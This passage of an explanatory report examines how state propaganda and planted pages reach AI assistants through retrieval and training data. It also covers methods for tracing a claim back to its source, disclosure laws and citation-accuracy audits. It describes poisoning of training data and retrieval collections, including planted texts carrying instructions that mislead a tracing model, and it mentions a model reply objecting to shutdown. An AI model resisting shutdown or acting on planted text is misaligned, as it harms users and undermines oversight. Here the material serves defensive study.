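GDI also tested a remedy that comes close to the missing comparison between answers with and without a campaign's pages. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). If the listed sites had been the main reason Claude agreed, blocking them should have made a clear difference. Other sites may have carried the same claims. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either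 direction.

The British think tank Demos tested five AI models on 50 claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to the Latvian news site lasi.lv's *Pētījums* ("Study"). The foundation describes itself as a human rights group. The Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set it up in 2021, and the EU and the US have both sanctioned it. Demos asked the models about the claims in English, French and German. In 52% of cases the models rejected or rebutted the claim. In 16.6% they used the foundation's material in a way that could help spread it, and in 30.9% they discussed the subject without mentioning that the information came from a sanctioned source.

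The OpenAI model in that study was GPT-4.1 Mini, which cited the group when asked about a story that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' remains in meat products. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model and that only developers, not ChatGPT users, had been able to use it. The Mistral model was also one of that company's small models. Results from a company's cheapest model may be a poor guide to the assistant most of its customers use.

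Models also differ widely in other tests. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda themes. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models ranked highest and all Mistral models finished in the bottom third, the same order as in GDI's test. A Claude model graded the answers, which could have biased the results towards Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its grading.

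### Questions asked in Russian

The Pravda network and NPR's test questions were both aimed largely at readers of English or other Western languages. Russian speakers outside Russia see different results. Together, two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the language of a question affects which sources an assistant uses far more than any recent campaign has.

The larger study comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research body that NATO accredits but doesn't command. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

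The Pravda network accounted for only 44 of 4,531 hostile-state citations, or 1%, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, an analysis of the report. The assistants mostly cited openly Russian institutions and media, such as the foreign ministry, the state news agency Sputnik and Ruwiki, a Russian alternative to Wikipedia. The rate also didn't rise before the election, though a campaign to influence voters might have raised it.

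This differs from what the centre suggested two months earlier. In September its director, Jānis Sārts, told the magazine *Ir* that deliberate poisoning of the models was the most likely explanation, according to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026), a report that AI relies more on Kremlin sources for Russian-language questions about the election. His researchers had asked a little over 50 questions and found Russian influence in about 40% of Russian-language answers. They had also tested a second country and found nothing similar, which seemed to point to an operation against Latvia. The November report compared Latvia with Sweden, which also held an election in 2026, and found hostile-state sources in 20.9% of the Russian-language answers for Sweden. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues now attribute the pattern mainly to how assistants retrieve Russian-language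 pages, and say Latvia's Russian-language media make it stronger.

Their results also suggest that data voids are not the whole explanation, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on topics with plenty of reliable writing. The share was 54.3% for questions about history, language and minorities, and 52.9% for questions about the parties' positions.

The data-void account could still hold if most of that writing is in Latvian or English, which would leave a void only in Russian. This may be part of the explanation, but the Swedish results suggest it is incomplete. In Arabic and Somali, no more than 0.6% of answers about Sweden cited such sources, even though there is presumably little reliable writing about Swedish party politics in Somali. A shortage of good pages seems to matter most when a state has spent decades publishing in the same language.

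How often the assistants cited hostile-state sources also depended on the wording of the question and the assistant used. When the researchers asked about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia, 80% of answers cited such a source, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights. For Russian-language questions about Latvia, the rate was 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI's tool. An earlier audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, had found a similar effect of wording. ISD asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and the rate was higher for questions biased in Russia's favour.

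These rates don't measure how often the answers were false. The answers about Latvia were generally factual, and the Russian foreign ministry is a reasonable source for what the Russian government thinks. But readers need to know whose view they are getting, and Defence24 reports that only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text of the answer.

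The second study, *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), covered many more countries and examined the news sources that seven AI systems cited. When users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media.

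State outlets have many readers at home, so assistants would show some of this preference even if they only followed popularity. The study therefore compared each outlet's share of citations with its share of web traffic. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the citations their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with similar traffic received only 0.61 times. The difference came from under-citing commercial outlets rather than over-citing state media. Commercial publishers have reasons to put articles behind paywalls and block AI crawlers that a government seeking readers doesn't have.

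### State media in the training data

The evidence above all concerns retrieval, where researchers can count the cited pages. Showing that a state has influenced a model's weights is much harder. DFRLab looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl and found about 40,000 pages from its English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It predicted that this would almost certainly skew future models' answers. But a single monthly crawl holds around two billion pages, so the share is tiny, and developers' filters may remove pages that are in the archive.

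DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that hadn't been through post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model continued a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model didn't reproduce text from "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network this way because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

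The RT result shows that a model can memorise a state's false story, but not that a chatbot built on that model would tell a user that the laboratories exist. Training rewards a model for continuing an RT article in RT's words, and the model would presumably continue a fact-check just as readily.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) suggests that state media in training data comes from well beyond one network. It describes a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Over the past decade, outlets whose governments control their editorial line have become much more common in English web crawls, relative to state-funded outlets with editorial independence. Controlled outlets are also over-represented in languages with little text online, such as Belarusian and Uyghur.

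*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to connect such text to a model's answers. It reports six studies, the first five on China.

**Text in the training data.** The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for copied wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training collection made from Common Crawl. They compared sequences of five words, using a measure called cosine similarity that runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical), and counted a match at 0.2. Two articles with 500 different sequences each would reach that level if they had 100 in common:

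100 ÷ √(500 × 500) = 0.2

About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia contributed. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of the copied text.

**Memorised phrases.** Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic with 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. They gave a model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The state's wording was very probably in their training data.

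To test cause and effect, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on Chinese text and then asked it 144 questions about China's leaders and political system. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it said no and called China a democracy.

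Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, including a random sample of web pages from which the researchers had removed the matching documents. Part of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text in general. But the scripted articles had a stronger effect than any other text, including unscripted state news on the same subjects from the same dates. The original model had seen little Chinese, and the new text came late in training, when small amounts of text tend to have large effects, so a commercial model would probably change less.

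**Answers in Chinese and English.** If state media in the training data affects commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers and gave them unlabelled to nine research assistants, who judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, so the difference wasn't just a more positive style in Chinese. When a language model judged the answers, the share was higher for bigger models (84.0% for GPT-4o compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5).

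The researchers also found the pattern when they used questions that real people had typed, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

**Other countries.** Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. They asked models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, in the local language and in English. In countries with less media freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest media, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

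The 37-country result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each study alone has other possible explanations. Their case is a good one, and it rests on how well the six studies fit together. They also repeated three of the studies with the newest models at publication and got the same results. But nobody can compare a commercial model with a copy trained on the same web text minus the state's.

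The studies measure favourable tone rather than false facts, which is their main limitation as evidence about planted claims. A model can praise a government without saying anything untrue, and the question about autocracy is about the closest the published examples come to a factual error. The Chinese government scripted those articles for Chinese newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. They worry that governments will now see a reason to influence models deliberately.

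Censorship probably adds to the effect. In the calculation about competing text, *n* / (*n* + *m*), any campaign can raise *n*, the number of documents on its side. The Pravda network can't control what other people write about Ukraine, but a government that controls the media can also lower *m*, the number of documents against it. If there were 250 documents on each side and censors removed 200 of the critical ones, the favourable share would rise from 50% to 83%.

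### What the studies jointly support

Older, openly state-run media have a better-documented influence on AI assistants than the covert networks that get most of the attention. The Pravda network reaches some answers, mostly to narrow questions, but its influence seems to shrink as the questions become more natural. It appeared in 12% of answers to NewsGuard's prompts, which the analysts built from the network's own stories, and accounted for 1% of the hostile-state citations in answers about the Latvian election. When NDR's journalists asked chatbots 30 questions, only two of the answers cited it, according to Centrum.cz.

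The data-void account and the NATO centre's findings can both be right. Data voids help explain why an assistant states something false, as Mistral did about Volnoye, but not why it cites Sputnik on a well-documented question and still gets the facts right. That depends more on who publishes freely and in quantity in the language of the question, which is also the best explanation for the slant in Waight and colleagues' experiments.

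Estimates of how many people this affects are still largely guesswork. The most direct attempt, the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, estimates that chatbots give people in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month, or roughly one for every 900 residents. The estimate multiplies survey figures on who uses chatbots for news by population, by Ukraine's share of Google searches and by further conversion rates, so an error at any step carries through to the total. It also assumes that people ask chatbots about Ukraine about as often as they search for it. The companies that run the assistants could count these answers from their own records, and Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to publish such a count.

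## Why is it hard to find where a model learned a claim?

A model's weights don't record the sources of its claims. During training, each batch of text changes billions of weights by tiny amounts, and every later batch changes the same weights again. The final weights reflect all these changes, but nobody can recover a particular one from them, just as nobody can work out a single payment from a bank balance. Asking the model where it learned something doesn't help much, because it answers by predicting likely text and may name a source that wasn't in its training data.

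### Retraining without the document

The most direct test, leave-one-out retraining, is to remove one document from the training data, retrain the model from scratch and see whether its answer changes. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls this test the conceptual gold standard.

One way to check whether a model learned a claim from a suspicious page is to retrain it without that page. This is too expensive for a large language model, because checking even one page would mean repeating the whole of pretraining. The largest OLMo 2 model learned from about 3.2 billion documents, so checking each of them would take about 3.2 billion training runs.

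One extra training run wouldn't be enough to show where a model learned a claim, because two models trained on identical data can still differ. Their starting weights are random, and so is the order in which they receive the documents. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but slowly. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a test on a small network trained on data about concrete. The results with and without any one example overlapped almost completely, and the difference emerged only after averaging a very large number of runs.

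### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were removed, without retraining the model. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a small model that recognised handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of actually removing an example and retraining.

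The influence of a document *z* on some measurement *f*, such as the log probability of a false answer, is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

and removing *z* from *N* training documents changes *f* by about −*I*(*z*) / *N*.

Here *θ* is the model's weights, and *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document *z*. Training on the document pushes the weights in the direction −∇*L*, while moving them in the direction ∇*f* would make the false answer more likely. *H*, the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement in the directions where that loss rises steeply.

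A document has a large influence if training on it shifts the model's weights towards the false answer and the other documents do little to counteract that shift.

### A claim on fifty pages

Suppose 50 nearly identical pages give a false birthplace for a minor Victorian officer, and five pages give the true one. The simple formula for competing text, *n* / (*n* + *m*), gives the following probabilities of the false answer for different numbers of copies.

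| Copies of the false claim | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% |
| 49 | 90.7% |
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing any one of the 50 pages lowers the probability by less than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who tested the pages one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though removing all 50 would make the false answer disappear. Random variation between runs would also hide such a small drop. If the probability typically varied by one point from run to run, it would take about 280 runs with the page and 280 without it to make the drop twice as large as the chance error.

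Adding up the 50 separate effects gives about eight points, but the true total is 91. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes this situation, in which removing one data point from a cluster barely changes a model but removing the whole cluster changes it much more. It found that influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing a group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions* describes the opposite error, in which two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, yet adding both has about the same effect as adding one. The table shows how both errors arise. The first copy adds almost 17 points and the fiftieth adds almost nothing, so the estimate depends on which copy the calculation starts from.

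Experiments on copied text found the same pattern. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), a record had about a third as much influence on the model's prediction of that same record when the training data contained near-duplicates. But the model reproduced the duplicated records far better, scoring about five times as high on a measure of overlap with the original text. For a unique record, the most influential training example had on average 9.1 times the influence of the next most influential, compared with only 1.3 times for a record with near-duplicates. The more widely a claim has been copied, the better a model learns it and the less any single page stands out as its source.

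A method that found all 50 pages still wouldn't show which came first. The original "Brazilian aardvark" edit would have no more effect on a model than a later page that copied it, even though none of the copies would exist without it. The original might not even be in the training data, since a program that removes duplicates can keep a copy and discard the page it came from. Finding the origin then takes the kind of work historians and Wikipedia editors do, such as comparing dates and old versions of pages.

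### Influence on large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended the method from models of about 300 million parameters to a language model with 52 billion. The main obstacle was *H*, which has a row and a column for every weight. They replaced it with an approximation that is much quicker to invert.

They found that influence was spread unevenly over many documents. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight answers they plotted, no passage scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

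In larger models, the influential passages also looked less like the answer. The researchers looked for the passages that influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For their smallest model, the passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about other subjects. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story about a ship's computer called Hal, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. A search for matching words would probably have missed both.

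A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. This suggests that when a model is asked who wrote the line about cowards and fools, pages that give the quotation and then the name "Thucydides" would influence its answer much more than pages that give the name first.

Influence functions poorly predict the results of actually retraining a modern network. Grosse and colleagues treated them as estimates of a small adjustment to the finished weights, and didn't test how well that captures what happens in training. They searched at least 10 million passages, but this was the only fraction of the pretraining text they could cover, so they probably missed some passages that had more influence. They also studied models before post-training, so their results help explain how a model became able to give an answer more than why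 a finished assistant gave it.

### Passages that influence a fact without stating it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a model's entire pretraining set of 365 million passages (160 billion tokens). For each passage, their method, TrackStar, stored a compressed record of how training on it would change the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. The records took up 87 terabytes.

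The researchers then traced 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is, and compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and Gecko ranks them by similarity of meaning. For each method, they checked whether the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

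| Method | Facts stated in the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than 2.5 times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar found.

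Many influential passages seemed to strengthen a general association. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the most influential passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have been guessing from the first name. Some other passages, including a podcast description, had nothing to do with the question.

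The better tool depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to remove a planted claim from the next training set should search for pages that state it. Measuring influence is more useful for explaining the present model's answer, but deleting the pages it identifies could remove harmless pages about orchestras. The gap between the two methods narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, so it may be smaller in current models.

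Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers marked as wrong. The top ten passages included one that stated the answer in only 28.5% of these cases, and many of those answers turned out to be correct. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. A false claim may therefore have no source to find. But this model answered only about a third of such questions correctly, and a better one would presumably guess less often.

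The effect in the table comes from an extra step at the end of training, because retraining was too expensive. It shows how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how the passage changed the model months earlier.

### Matching a model's words to its training data

A much faster approach is to search the training text for pieces of the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

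The tool is fast because it uses an index of the training text that was sorted in advance, much as alphabetical order makes a name quick to find in a telephone directory. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those with the least common words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it would keep 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. A user who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can see training documents that contain those words and, for most web pages, open the original address.

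If more than ten documents contain the same words, the tool shows ten of them at random. If a false sentence appeared in 50 documents, the tool would have a 20% chance of showing the original.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a document that matches a model's answer as the cause of that answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. A fact-check that quotes a hoax contains the same words as the hoax, and a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents that had nothing to do with the answer. A model can also learn a claim from several differently worded pages and state it in words that no document contains.

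A small change in wording can break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and functions. Each new name split a long match into short pieces that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. Rewriting web pages with a language model before training should cause a similar problem for prose. In Graf and colleagues' test, most planted claims survived such rewriting. A search of the rewritten collection could still find them, but their wording might no longer match the original page.

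Several tools from 2026 improve parts of the tracing process. SimpleTrace, described in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), traced 64 texts in 7.4 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for a rebuilt version of OLMoTrace. Like OLMoTrace, it matches words, so it is no better at establishing causes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues train the model slightly towards its own answer and slightly away from it, then check which training texts it predicts better or worse. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call data attribution a fundamental open problem.

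*DataDignity* (2026) comes closest to the case of a planted fact. The researchers trained models on invented encyclopedia articles and then tried to find the article behind each answer. The candidates included decoys on the same topic with the crucial facts removed, so a method couldn't succeed by recognising the topic alone. One of their methods, which combined text search with data on the model's internal activity, beat the best search method in most comparisons. The researchers could check each result because they knew the correct article, which is rarely possible with real training data.

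A developer can also prepare for tracing before training begins. *DebugLM* (2026) adds tags to the training data so that the model learns to name the dataset behind an answer. The tag could show whether an answer came from a medical collection or a set of quiz questions, but a tag reading "Common Crawl" would still leave billions of pages to search.

### Tracing a claim through retrieval

A claim is much easier to trace when an assistant answers from retrieved documents, because the system can log the search query, the documents returned and the exact text that went into the prompt. If the assistant retrieved ten pages, an investigator can check those ten first.

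The ideal test also becomes practical, because the operator can delete a page from the prompt and ask the question again in seconds. If three of the ten pages make the same false claim, removing one may still change nothing, but there are only 1,023 ways to remove one or more of ten pages, so a computer could try them all. If the false answer remains with every page gone, it probably came from the weights. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) surveys programs that estimate each passage's contribution with less computation.

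*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presented RAGForensics, the first system for finding planted texts after a user reports a wrong answer. It uses a language model to judge which retrieved texts led to the error. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that some planted texts evade this check because they contain instructions that also mislead the judging model. In one such attack, RAGForensics missed 79% to 87% of the planted texts.

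Their own system, RAGOrigin, looks for texts that meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition that Zou and colleagues described. It works in three steps:

1. **Narrow the search.** RAGOrigin ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and gives the model five texts at a time. It stops once half of the groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, the 20 texts in those four groups become the candidates. This can catch planted texts that ranked just too low to be read the first time.
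2. **Score each candidate.** The score averages three measures, which are the text's similarity to the question, how easily a model can predict the question from the text, and how likely the wrong answer becomes when the model reads only that text.
3. **Split the scores into two groups.** RAGOrigin treats the higher-scoring group as planted, so nobody has to choose a threshold or know how many texts to expect.

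Researchers tested RAGOrigin on five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with nine kinds of attack. Among the candidate texts, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. The attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time before the researchers removed the flagged texts, and no more than 1% of the time afterwards. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a powerful machine and cost less than a tenth of a cent. ContextCite, a general tool for finding which parts of a prompt support an answer, correctly classified only 64% to 76% of texts on one of the collections. RAGOrigin also remained effective on that collection when the attackers knew exactly how it worked.

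These are very good results, but the test conditions made tracing easier. The researchers assumed that users report errors honestly and that a planted text caused each error. In practice, wrong answers also come from hallucination. RAGOrigin always splits its candidate texts into two groups, so an operator needs a separate way to check whether a planted text caused the error. A score also cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. After RAGOrigin identifies a text, somebody still has to find out who wrote it and where that person got the claim.

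*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search to the exact characters in the document that are responsible. If someone planted a comment under a sound article, the operator could then remove the comment and keep the article.

All these methods need the operator's logs, and RAGOrigin also needs the full collection. An ordinary user of a web assistant has neither. The user sees the links the assistant displays, which may not be all the pages it read or the ones it relied on. A page may also have changed since the assistant read it.

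### What the law makes developers disclose

Tracing a claim to its source requires access to the training data, which most developers don't publish, although two laws require some disclosure. Outsiders can look for memorised phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media, but this shows only that a model probably saw certain wording, not which page it came from.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, requires companies to name the large public datasets they used. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled themselves, ranked by the amount of content collected, though small companies can list fewer. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

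California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires a high-level summary of the datasets used to train a model. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a summary may give a dataset's source and the period when the developer collected it. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the California law in December 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company mainly argues that the law compels it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the required summary to an ingredient label. (Rashkovich works for a group that filed a brief against the suit.) A federal judge refused to suspend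 the law while the case continues. Weld (2026) reports in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* that California has asked the appeals court to uphold that refusal because the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency. The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

Neither law would let an outsider find a planted page. A small site like Ron Stoner's 6nimmt.com would almost certainly fall outside the top 10% of domains. A comment planted under a newspaper article would be listed under the newspaper's domain, which wouldn't look suspicious. If a company names Common Crawl as a source, an outsider can check whether the archive holds a particular page, but not whether the page passed the company's filters.

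The summaries are more useful for ruling sources out. If a developer stopped collecting data before a false claim first appeared online, the model must have got the claim some other way, most likely through search. An outsider trying to identify a page in the training data would need to search the data or have the company do it. Liu and colleagues' tool works for any model whose owner has the full training data, so a company could let people submit a sentence and see which pages contain it without releasing the data. Neither the EU nor California requires companies to offer such a search.

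## Do citations let a reader check an answer?

An ordinary user can't see an assistant's logs, but most assistants that search the web put links next to their sentences. Four separate questions arise about each link:

- Does the page exist?
- Does it support the sentence?
- Did the model use it to write the sentence?
- Is the claim true?

A planted page can pass the first three checks. Ron Stoner's website names him as the 6 Nimmt! world champion, a title he made up. If an assistant cites the site for the champion's name, the page exists, it names Stoner, and the model may well have taken the name from it.

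### Links that don't open

Whether a page exists is the easiest of the four to test. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried the links that ten models and research agents gave in their answers. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all the links were dead and had no archived copy, which suggests that the models made up those addresses, though a few may have been real pages that the archive missed.

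The other dead links had once worked. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, but the reader couldn't open it because the government had shut down the address months earlier.

Software can fix much of the problem of dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to test links before finishing an answer, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

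A working link may still lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical research questions to three models and checked the papers they cited. It found that nearly all the papers existed, apart from those cited by one model that invented clinical trial numbers. But only 37.4% of the real papers fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% didn't support it at all.

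### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, made the first measurement of how well citations support the answers of commercial AI search engines. They used two measures:

Citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ all sentences that make a claim about the world

Citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

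A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support it fully but no single one does. This invented answer about the Thucydides quotation has four sentences and five citations, labelled A to E.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thucydides wrote the line about cowards and fools (A, B). | A credits him with it. B describes Athens and doesn't mention the line. | Yes | A |
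| Thucydides was a historian and a general (C, D). | C calls him a historian, and D calls him a general. | Yes | C, D |
| He spent years in exile (E). | E lists translations of his book. | No | None |
| He never finished his history. | There is no citation. | No | None |

Recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, and precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. The only false sentence counts as fully supported because page A repeats the misquotation, and both unsupported sentences are true. Recall and precision measure how easily a reader can trace an answer to its sources, but not whether the sources are right.

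Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines in early 2023 and had people judge the answers. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The engines whose answers seemed most helpful tended to have the lowest precision, though with only four engines that pattern could easily be chance. The researchers suggested that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

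### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews in early 2026 found very different levels of support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split 7,583 overviews for trending searches into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of these claims. They didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

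The AI company Oumi tested AI overviews on difficult factual questions at the request of The New York Times. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews gave the correct answer, but the linked sources supported only 67% of the claims. The overviews were both correct and fully supported in 39% of cases.

Part of the gap between 11% and 33% comes from what each audit treated as the source. Many of Google's links open a page at a particular passage. Oumi checked claims against those passages alone, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of every page the overview cited. They passed a claim if any of the pages contained it, even if a reader would have to search all of them, typically eight, to find it. Oumi's questions were probably harder too, since many of the trending searches were about sport and entertainment.

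Google objected that Oumi's question set contained errors and didn't reflect real searches. Errors in the answer key could distort the accuracy figure, but they would affect the support figure less because it is based on comparing each overview with the pages it links to.

More accurate answers weren't easier to check. Oumi compared answers to 158 questions from before and after Google upgraded the model behind the overviews. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct and included an unsupported claim also rose, from 37% to 56%.

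A reader who opens the links will catch some errors. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the New York Times report, describes a Google AI overview that said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's website, which listed Ma. The links were little help in another case, where the overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

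Seo and colleagues covered more products, asking ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They examined 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence with the citation distorted the cited page or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models.

They also rated whether each type of source suited the question and judged 27.1% unsuitable, such as a personal blog cited for medical advice. Models that did well at choosing suitable sources often did badly at representing them accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so sending assistants to better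 websites wouldn't be enough to fix their citations.

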